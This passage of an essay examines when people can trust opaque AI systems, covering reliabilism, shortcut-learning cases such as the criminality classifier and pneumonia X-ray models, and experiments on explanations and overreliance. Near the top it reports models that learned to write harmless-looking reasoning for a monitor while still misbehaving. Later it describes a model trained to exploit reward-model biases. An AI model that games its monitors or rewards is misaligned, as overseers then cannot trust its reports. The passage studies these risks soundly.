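The recipient can also ask a source to commit to its explanation before the result is known. If an adviser says "judge this team by its last three years," she can ask the adviser to write down which years will count for the next fund before its record comes out, so that the adviser can't fit the explanation to the record. Similarly, she can ask an AI system which change would reverse its answer and then make the change, as Kalyvas and colleagues did.

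These checks stop being useful if the source learns to pass them without becoming more truthful. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. A high score on the hint test would likewise mean less for a model trained on that test. Mayne and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how far results from ordinary questions, where a model has no clear incentive to misreport, apply to cases where it has one.

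A recipient who can check the conclusion directly doesn't need to find out whether the explanation is true. A driver whose mechanic says that her brake pads are worn can ask to see them. If the mechanic has already thrown them away, she has only his account of how he knew, and its value depends on how often he would have said the same about good pads.

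## Choosing between the explanation and the track record

The driver whose mechanic has thrown away her old brake pads could ignore his explanation and ask how often his diagnoses are right. If an inspector has checked 500 of them and agreed with 480, she has good reason to believe this one, however he says he reached it. Some philosophers think people should treat opaque AI systems the same way.

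### Believing an output because the source is reliable

The philosopher Juan Durán calls his version of this view *computational reliabilism*. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. Under the first, which he attributes to supporters of transparency, someone must show her, directly or indirectly, the steps that led to the output, and she must have reasons to believe that those really were the steps. Under his own definition, she is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time.

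Durán takes this to mean a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, including cases nobody has tried yet. A good track record is only evidence of that tendency. He describes three kinds of evidence, which he calls *reliability indicators*. The first is technical performance, such as low error rates on new data. The second is scientific practice, which includes whether experts helped to build the system and whether its concepts fit established knowledge. The third is social, and covers whether other scientists have debated, replicated and accepted the results.

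Durán's example of a system that does well is BenevolentAI. In 2020, its users searched biomedical data and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system's designers had built in accepted models of how genes, diseases and drugs are related. Other researchers objected that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. BenevolentAI's users largely accepted this, and later laboratory tests supported the drug. Durán thinks the dispute helped make the system's output more believable.

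Durán's definition doesn't require the recipient to know that the algorithm is reliable, so she could be in the position of Norman the clairvoyant, who was always right but had no evidence of it. In practice she has to look at the indicators, and finding out which medical theories the designers used tells her a good deal about how the system reaches its conclusions. Durán classes such facts as external to the algorithm, but they are still general process explanations. He thinks she doesn't need a trace of how the algorithm produced this particular output.

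Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, gave a further argument against relying on such traces. If a doctor doesn't understand a program that diagnoses skin cancer, someone may offer her a second program that explains the first one's diagnosis by the size, shape and colour of the mole. But the second program may be just as opaque, so she has no more reason to trust the explanation than the diagnosis. This is a fair warning about attractive heat maps, but it doesn't show that opaque explanations can never be trusted. A doctor who can trust an opaque diagnosis because the program has proved reliable can trust an opaque explanation for the same reason, provided somebody has tested whether the explanations are faithful to the first program.

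The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine, which Buijsman recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). London pointed out that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work, and saw no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a theory predicted that this would stop the cancer returning, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London concluded that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one would harm patients, and called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard set out to answer this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical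 AI* (2022).

The comparison with aspirin is limited. An aspirin tablet is much the same in every hospital, so a trial in one place is a good guide to what will happen in another. A program that reads scans may depend on the make of the scanner or the habits of the staff, possibly without anyone knowing, so its results in one hospital may be a poorer guide to its results in another.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen raises a related objection to scientists' use of opaque systems. She argues that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their work. If an opaque program has sorted the data, no researcher can give the criteria behind each classification, so nobody can take informed responsibility for it. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this would rule out trust in human scientists too, because their minds are also opaque. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's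 disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, but she can't be sure that nothing else influenced her. If those three things are enough for us to trust her, Peters argues, they could be enough for us to trust an opaque program.

The people who explained their choice of stockings are evidence for Peters's claim about human minds. But colleagues have long experience of how radiologists go wrong, and much less of how a new program does. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, a mistake a driving instructor wouldn't think to test for. Peters doesn't think reliability alone is enough. He also wants scientists to help design the systems, and explanations that are understandable, consistent and sufficiently faithful.

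### The face classifier

Durán's example of a system that fails is a program meant to recognise criminals. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them criminals according to the police. In the paper they defended in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016), they reported that it classified 89.51 per cent of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for 61 per cent. Durán's figure of about 95 per cent comes from the network's AUC of 0.954, which is the chance that it ranks a random criminal above a random non-criminal.

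Durán accepts that the network was accurate on these photographs but denies that its output justifies anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang built the network without any input from research on crime, so the network does badly on the second kind of indicator. He thinks transparency would not have helped, since a trace of the calculations would only show how the network gets from a face to a label.

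The two sets of photographs also came from different sources. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits from the police. Wu and Zhang had collected the others from the internet, and companies such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of those for their websites. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, pointed out that any consistent difference between the two sources would match the labels perfectly. A network that could tell an identity portrait from a company portrait would therefore get a high score without learning anything about criminals.

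Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out some explanations of this sort. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to about 48 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so this test can't show whether the network was using the source. The researchers also added visual noise to mask any traces of particular cameras, and the network still got 77 per cent right. That is evidence that camera traces didn't account for all of its accuracy, but it does nothing to rule out differences in expression.

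Critics thought that the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked somewhat more relaxed. But one of the features that best separated the two groups was the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, which was about a fifth smaller for the criminals. Even a faint smile would widen that angle. Wu and Zhang also admitted that they could not control for social class, and guessed that the network would have done worse if they had.

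Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They trained a simple classifier on police mugshots and on photographs from a standard collection of faces, and it correctly classified 95.86 per cent of the photographs they had held back. When they then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, whose subjects presumably had few or no convictions, it labelled 63 per cent of the portraits criminal.

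The example supports Durán on one point. It shows that a high score isn't enough, and that people can discover this without tracing the network's calculations, just by knowing where the photographs came from. But he rejects the network on the grounds that nobody can tell from facial traits alone whether a man is a criminal, and to apply that reason he has to know that the network uses nothing else. A more detailed explanation would have been even more useful. If it had shown that the network relied on the corners of the mouth, Wu and Zhang could have photographed the same men with and without a smile and checked whether the label changed. Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation could, in principle, show that a program had ignored the scientifically relevant features.

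Poor fit with existing knowledge is a weaker objection by itself, because it would also apply to a program that had found a real but unsuspected sign of disease. Durán thinks that such a program's outputs can become believable later, once scientists have tested them and connected them with what they already know.

The classifier also shows a problem with his definition. Wu and Zhang calculated what would happen if their network kept its accuracy outside the laboratory. They took China's crime rate as 0.36 per cent, and assumed that the network would label 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men as criminal. The odds that a random man is a criminal are then about 1 to 277. The label multiplies them by 0.89/0.07, or about 12.7, which gives odds of about 1 to 22 and a probability of 4.39 per cent. Such a network would classify about 93 per cent of all men correctly, so most of its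 outputs would be true, but about 96 per cent of the men it labelled criminal would be innocent. A recipient therefore needs to know how often the source is right when it gives this particular answer about people like the one she is judging.

### Whether past success applies to this case

In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right, even when someone other than his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions. A commission that included a vet and a circus manager found no sign of trickery.

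The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans on cards with numbers on them. The horse gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time if the questioner knew the number, and 8 per cent if the questioner didn't. In another series, with Hans in large blinders, he was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he couldn't. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and, without realising it, raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement.

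Anyone using Hans as a calculator would have had to ask him sums they couldn't do themselves. His impressive record came from sums whose answers the questioner already knew, so it was almost irrelevant to that use. Every track record has a mild form of this weakness, because it covers only cases where someone has found out the right answer, and those may differ from the cases people need help with.

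A reliabilist can reply that Pfungst never looked inside the horse's head and just collected a better track record, one that covered more conditions. But Hans might have depended on the stable, the time of day or the sound of a voice, and no one can test every combination. Pfungst needed a guess about what the horse was doing to decide what to vary. Once he had confirmed it, anybody could predict, without testing, that Hans would fail in the dark or with a questioner behind a screen. The main argument for explanations is that they help the recipient judge which cases in a source's track record are like hers.

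Like Hans, programs that read chest X-rays have got answers right by using the wrong cues. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on images from two hospital systems in the United States. About 34 per cent of the images from one showed pneumonia, and about 1 per cent from the other did. On new images from the same two places, the network had an AUC of 0.931, but a program that only recognised which hospital an image came from would have scored 0.861. At a third hospital, the network's AUC fell to 0.815. Heat maps suggested that it had been using features such as the small metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image.

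An overall score can also hide a fault. When a lung collapses, doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a program that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a drain and 0.77 for those who didn't, so the program did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would have trusted the program too much for an untreated patient. If she had known that it was partly detecting drains, she could have guessed that the figure was too high for such a patient.

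The best-known case also involves pneumonia. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, describes researchers who wanted to predict which patients had a low risk of dying and could recover at home. An opaque neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a simpler model, trained on the same data and made of readable rules, rated patients with asthma as low risk, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

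An example with invented numbers shows why this would have mattered. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care, 20 in 100 would die at home, and 10 in 100 other patients die in hospital. A prediction of 5 per cent for asthma patients is then correct as long as they keep getting intensive care. But a hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, and 15 more of every 100 would die. Checking the model against more of the same hospital's records would not reveal the problem, because hardly any asthma patients in those records went without intensive care.

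Durán, by contrast, thinks the model did well on technical and scientific grounds, and that doctors found it unreliable because they expected predictions based on the same standard of care for everyone. To him, the case shows why the judgement of a wider community matters. His reading is reasonable, but the doctors could object only because somebody had shown them the rule.

However, the case gives weaker support for explaining opaque systems. Sullivan notes that, as far as she knows, nobody applied explanation methods to the neural network. The researchers inferred that it had probably learned something similar to what the simpler model had learned, and they decided not to use the network. The rule also alarmed only people who knew about asthma. If it had concerned an obscure blood test, they might have taken it for a discovery.

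### When a good model and a true explanation are not enough

The statement "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" was a faithful report of what the rule-based model did, and the model predicted well, but the statement is false as a claim about asthma. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it is always possible for an explanation to be faithful to a model that predicts well and still be false about the phenomenon. They are concerned with scientists who train a model on some phenomenon, explain the model, and then treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon.

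Their argument involves three things: the process in the world (*f*), the model that predicts it (*h\**), and the explanation of the model (*g\**). Scientists check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the world works, so a model could pass both perfectly and still reach its predictions through a process different from the one in the world.

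Suppose a program predicts storms from barometer readings and is always right. An explanation that it relies on the barometer is completely faithful. The predictions and the explanation would be the same whether low air pressure causes both the low readings and the storms, or the low readings themselves cause the storms. So they can't help anyone find out which is true. Someone could find out by changing a barometer's reading and checking whether the weather changes too.

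Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation of a reliable model can at most suggest how the phenomenon might work, and only with outside support, such as established theory or a way to test the idea. They agree with reliabilists that someone who only wants to know whether a storm is coming can trust the prediction without an explanation or outside support.

But people often want a prediction so they can act on it, and acting may change the outcome. A barometer is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs to know what causes what, because the decision affects the patient's chances of survival. An explanation of the model won't establish the causes by itself, but it can prompt doctors to use what they already know, as the asthma rule did.

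### How often explanations miss hidden faults

If explanations are mainly useful for revealing that a system depends on the wrong thing, it matters how often they succeed. The famous successes are a poor guide to this rate, because researchers rarely publish papers about faults that their heat maps failed to reveal. A fair test needs models whose faults the researchers already know.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test in 2022, mostly on image classifiers from before the current generation of AI systems. They trained models on pictures with planted clues, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the models relied on those clues. They then tried three types of explanation. One highlighted the parts of a picture that affected the answer, another measured how strongly a model responded to a concept people had chosen, and the third listed the training pictures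 that had most influenced the answer. None was effective when the user didn't already know which clue to look for. They did especially badly with the blur, which has no single location to highlight. The highlighting methods also pointed to clues that a model wasn't using.

Peters thinks developers can do better by combining methods. They can cover the highlighted part of an image to see whether the answer changes, compare several explanation methods, or repeat the analysis on different data. These checks are good at showing whether a suspected feature matters but less good at finding features to suspect, which is what the methods failed to do in 2022.

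Newer tests on language models have had mixed results. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit known biases in the programs that score such models' answers, then challenged four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams knew there was something to find, and the training data may have helped them more than the internal evidence. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues described in the last section, tools for reading a model's internal activity helped only a little or not at all.

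A method that often misses faults can still be worth using, but a clean result from it should provide little reassurance. In the table, which again uses invented figures, 10 of every 100 models that have passed the usual tests have a hidden fault.

| Check | Faulty models it flags | Sound models it flags | Chance of a fault if flagged | Chance of a fault if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at heat maps | 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
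| Testing at another hospital | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |

A doctor who sees a sensible heat map should lower her estimate of the chance of a fault only from 10 to 8 per cent. The second test does much better, but only if the other hospital doesn't share the fault. If both hospitals send asthma patients to intensive care, as they probably do, the test would miss that problem. The two checks work best together, because she can use the explanation to decide what to test and then find out whether it matters.

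### Believing an output and permitting its use

Whether a recipient should believe what the system says is a separate question from whether a hospital or a court should be allowed to use it, and people on both sides of the debate sometimes confuse the two. Durán and Jongsma keep them apart. They think reliability justifies a doctor in believing an output but isn't enough to justify acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

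Sullivan gives an example in which similar evidence justifies one decision but not another. Living in a certain postcode may raise a person's risk of cancer, because of old industrial pollution, and her risk of arrest, because of how the police work there. A doctor can reasonably offer her extra screening because of her postcode, but a judge who refused her parole for the same reason would be treating her unfairly, even if the arrest statistic were just as accurate.

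*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes the two main positions on when a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output. The *Explanation View* is that she is justified only if someone offers her a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced the output. The *Validation View* is that she is justified if the system has passed the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. The views conflict if any validated system lacks an explanation, because only the Validation View would then justify using its output. They could both be wrong if justified use requires something besides validation that isn't an explanation.

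Holm considers two objections to the Explanation View. The first is that a heat map shows which areas the program relied on but not what it detected there, and doctors tend to assume that it detected whatever they would have seen. The second is that post-hoc explanations only approximate what the program did. Holm answers that a map can come with a written description, and that approximations can be good explanations. The ideal gas law, for instance, simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in *Hastings Center Report*, similarly argues that even approximations can help clinicians understand opaque systems and justify their decisions.

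Holm's own case for explanations rests on what doctors owe their patients. He borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor may have good reason to think the system is right, because it has passed its tests. But she and her doctor are supposed to decide together, and the doctor can't tell her why this option is better than the others.

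This is persuasive, but it's less clear that she needs an account of how the system works. Survival rates and side effects for each treatment might help her more, and those are supporting reasons. She does seem to need one fact about the process, which is the goal the system used to rank treatments. If it ranked them only by how likely the cancer was to return, a patient who cares more about avoiding major surgery should know that before she gives the ranking any weight. Holm makes the related point that no prediction can settle what to do without some view of what matters to the patient.

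Buijsman argues that explanations matter even to someone who cares only about results, though he doesn't claim they are necessary for justified belief. In his view, a more accurate system doesn't always lead to better decisions, because in high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, and people often follow the system when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right.

Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no diagnoses, a program is right about 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the program is right in 18, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. The doctor gets 80 right if she always sticks to her own opinion, 90 if she always defers to the program, and 98 if she can always tell which of them is right when they disagree. The program is equally accurate in all three situations, so her results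 also depend on when she defers to it.

Buijsman's other argument concerns mistakes that are discovered later. A patient or loan applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the reasoning behind it, because she may accept all the facts and still think that the conclusion doesn't follow. Developers also need to know why a system failed to prevent the same failure from happening again. He admits that this last point may be partly wishful thinking, since developers have few ways to correct a single fault in a neural network even when they understand it. He also grants that if an opaque system still leads to better results, people who care only about results have no grounds to object to it.

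Buijsman doesn't want to ban opaque systems, and neither does Blackman, whose review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against letting them act on their own but not against using them at all. Buijsman proposes avoiding systems that give people a decision to approve, and using AI in ways that leave people able to explain the decision themselves. For example, an opaque program might draw a radiologist's attention to a patch on a scan she would otherwise have missed. She then examines it and makes her own diagnosis, and if the patient asks why, she can show him the patch.

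## Testing whether explanations improve people's judgements

A doctor gets the most from a diagnostic program if she accepts its answers when they are right and rejects them when they are wrong. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. To test whether explanations help people do this, researchers randomly assign them to see an AI system's answers either alone or with explanations, then compare the two groups' decisions.

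To measure what explanations add, a test has to show the source's answers both to the people who get explanations and to those who don't. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 university students hard visual puzzles. Students working alone solved 24.6 per cent of them. Every group that saw an AI system's answers solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities made no significant difference. If the researchers had compared only the students who got explanations with those who worked alone, explanations would have seemed to more than double accuracy.

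### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. People can accept each answer or choose the other one. The table gives invented results.

| | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 17 (85%) |
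| Gap between the two rates | 27.5 points | 10 points |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 79 |

With explanations, people accept six more right answers and five more wrong ones. They have become more willing to accept any answer, and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy still rises from 78 to 79 per cent, so the explanations would seem slightly helpful in a study that reported only accuracy, even though accepting every answer without reading it would score 80 per cent.

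The gap is a rough measure because it has to shrink as people get close to accepting everything. Psychologists often use *d′* ("d-prime") instead, which is meant to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Here *d′* also falls, from about 0.90 to 0.61.

Whether explanations like these raise accuracy depends on how often the AI system is right. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, but the system was right only 60 per cent of the time, the explanations would lower accuracy from 68.5 to 63 per cent. If it was right 95 per cent of the time, they would raise accuracy from about 85 to 91 per cent. Accuracy would be the same with or without the explanations if the system was right about 77 per cent of the time.

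Whether explanations help also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The explanations in the table prevent six cases of *underreliance* (rejecting a right answer) but cause five of *overreliance* (accepting a wrong one). If accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, people would be better off without the explanations.

Some studies can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its researchers tested only cases where the AI system's advice was correct, so anything that made people more willing to accept advice would have improved their scores. The researchers acknowledged that wrong advice might have a different effect.

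### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a similar problem in earlier research. Many studies had found that people did better with an AI system that gave explanations, but the systems were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the system alone 87.0 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. Anything that made people defer to the system more would have improved the results, and using the system alone would have improved them most.

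Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which an AI system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. The third used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some people saw the system's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw highlighted words in the review or, for the LSAT questions, short arguments that a person had written. In the review tasks, the researchers paid extra for scores above 90 per cent, which nobody could reach by copying the system.

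People working alone judged 82 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, and the system judged 84 per cent correctly. People who saw the system's answers and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

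The researchers also tried presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often on those questions, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They could learn that an answer was doubtful without learning which one was right.

People's opinions of the explanations weren't a good guide to whether they helped, either. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw explanations with phrases chosen by a human expert found the system's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its answers and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

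In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians saw descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They did two cases alone and then six with an AI model. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

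| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy of clinicians alone |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To spot the bias, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, guess that the model was using it as a sign of age, and realise that age alone was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

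### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them is too much work. They tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI system named the correct exit 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw a path to the exit it named drawn on the maze, and this path went through a wall if the system was wrong.

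In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy on large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no detectable difference to overreliance on small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). This fits the researchers' theory fairly well. Checking the path saves a lot of work in a large maze but little in a small one, because a person can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check the path. However, the researchers had also expected a benefit on the medium mazes.

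Later experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much people earned for correct decisions. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a drawn path, people accepted more wrong answers, about as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct decision earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

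These results agree with Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help by making answers easier to verify. They also show that overreliance isn't inevitable. But the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can give a sensible-looking reason for a wrong answer, and the reader may then have no visible mistake to notice.

### Explanations written by language models

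In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a language model's explanations tended to overestimate how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the model GPT-4o. Some also read an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

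None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy. People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase was about as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but didn't raise reliance further, possibly because people found them unconvincing.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, tested the effect of explaining an AI system's advice, which was based on several kinds of data. People who received explanations accepted 74.6 per cent of right advice, compared with 69.9 per cent for those who did not. They overrode 37.7 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 40.0 per cent for those without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved decisions overall, but the paper cautions against taking this as evidence that they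 helped people tell right advice from wrong.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations made people accept more answers, including wrong ones. But people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency, such as two statements that couldn't both be true. Links to sources made people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

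The links may have worked because people trusted the sources' reputations, not because they checked the facts. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and that Kim and colleagues had made sure the sources were accurate. If people did rely on reputation, a model that cited reputable sources for false claims could mislead them.

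Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach and removed the sources' names. They gave 208 people eight claims each, with a language model's verdict on whether each claim was true and a certainty score for the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. People then decided whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

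The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But 83 per cent of people without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of those with them. People seem to have used the explanations partly as summaries, which saved time without making them noticeably worse at spotting errors. A summary that left out the important evidence could have misled them.

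The experiment is weaker evidence that access to documents improves judgement, because every participant had access. Participants said they used the documents more than anything else, and the researchers think this may be why explanations didn't increase overreliance. To test that, they would need a group without documents.

In early trials of the experiment, the researchers asked volunteers only whether each claim was true. The volunteers often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question to get them to pay attention to it.

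### When explanations clearly helped

The clearest success with language models comes from Cohen and colleagues. After the visual puzzles, they gave 80 other students ten LSAT questions each with ChatGPT-5's answers, chosen so that six of the answers were right and four wrong. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5 per cent, and those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5 per cent. The group with explanations was the only one to score higher than the model's own 60 per cent.

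The students with explanations accepted 89.2 per cent of the right answers and replaced 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones with the correct answer. These figures account for the score:

0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5

The table compares this result with those of the other experiments that report right and wrong answers separately. An answer counts as "caught" if people overrode it in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, wanted more research on it in Warren and colleagues' experiment, or corrected it in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

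| Experiment | Right answers accepted, without → with explanations | Wrong answers caught, without → with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the certainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 64.5% → 67.9% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

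Both figures rise only in the last row, and by a lot, but each version of that experiment had only 20 students. The paper also gives the same test statistic for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, which is unlikely and may be a copying mistake. The experiment needs repeating with more people.

Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit from explanations of LSAT questions, which is also puzzling. Cohen and colleagues also tried explanations from that study, and students who read them scored only 55.5 per cent. Those explanations were at most a couple of sentences long, and a person had written a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. ChatGPT-5's explanations of its wrong answers may have contained flaws that students could spot, as people did with the bad arguments in Trouche and colleagues' experiments. If so, more convincing explanations of wrong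 answers would help students less.

Researchers can also train a model to give explanations that help people decide. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The researchers collected people's decisions, trained a program to imitate them, and used it to improve the explanations. People who read the improved explanations were right 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 to 55.2 per cent for five other types of explanation.

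When the researchers used a language model's decisions instead of real people's, the resulting explanations were among the five less successful types. With the original explanations, the language model was right 76.4 per cent of the time, while people did little better than guessing. Experiments that use a model in place of people, like Guo and colleagues' test with an AI auditor, may therefore overestimate how much an explanation helps. The training method is also risky because a company could use it to produce explanations that make people buy things.

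### What the combined results show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI systems did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference to either comparison. They suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations and more into studying how people and AI systems divide up the work.

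In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update covering generative AI, including language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI system alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

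That finding is more favourable to explanations than the 2024 result, but it doesn't show that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gain is relative to people who had no AI system, so if the systems were more accurate than the people, explanations that made people accept every answer would produce the same pattern. The studies with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks or the quality of their AI systems. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and say it can't establish causes.

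### Why the experiments disagree

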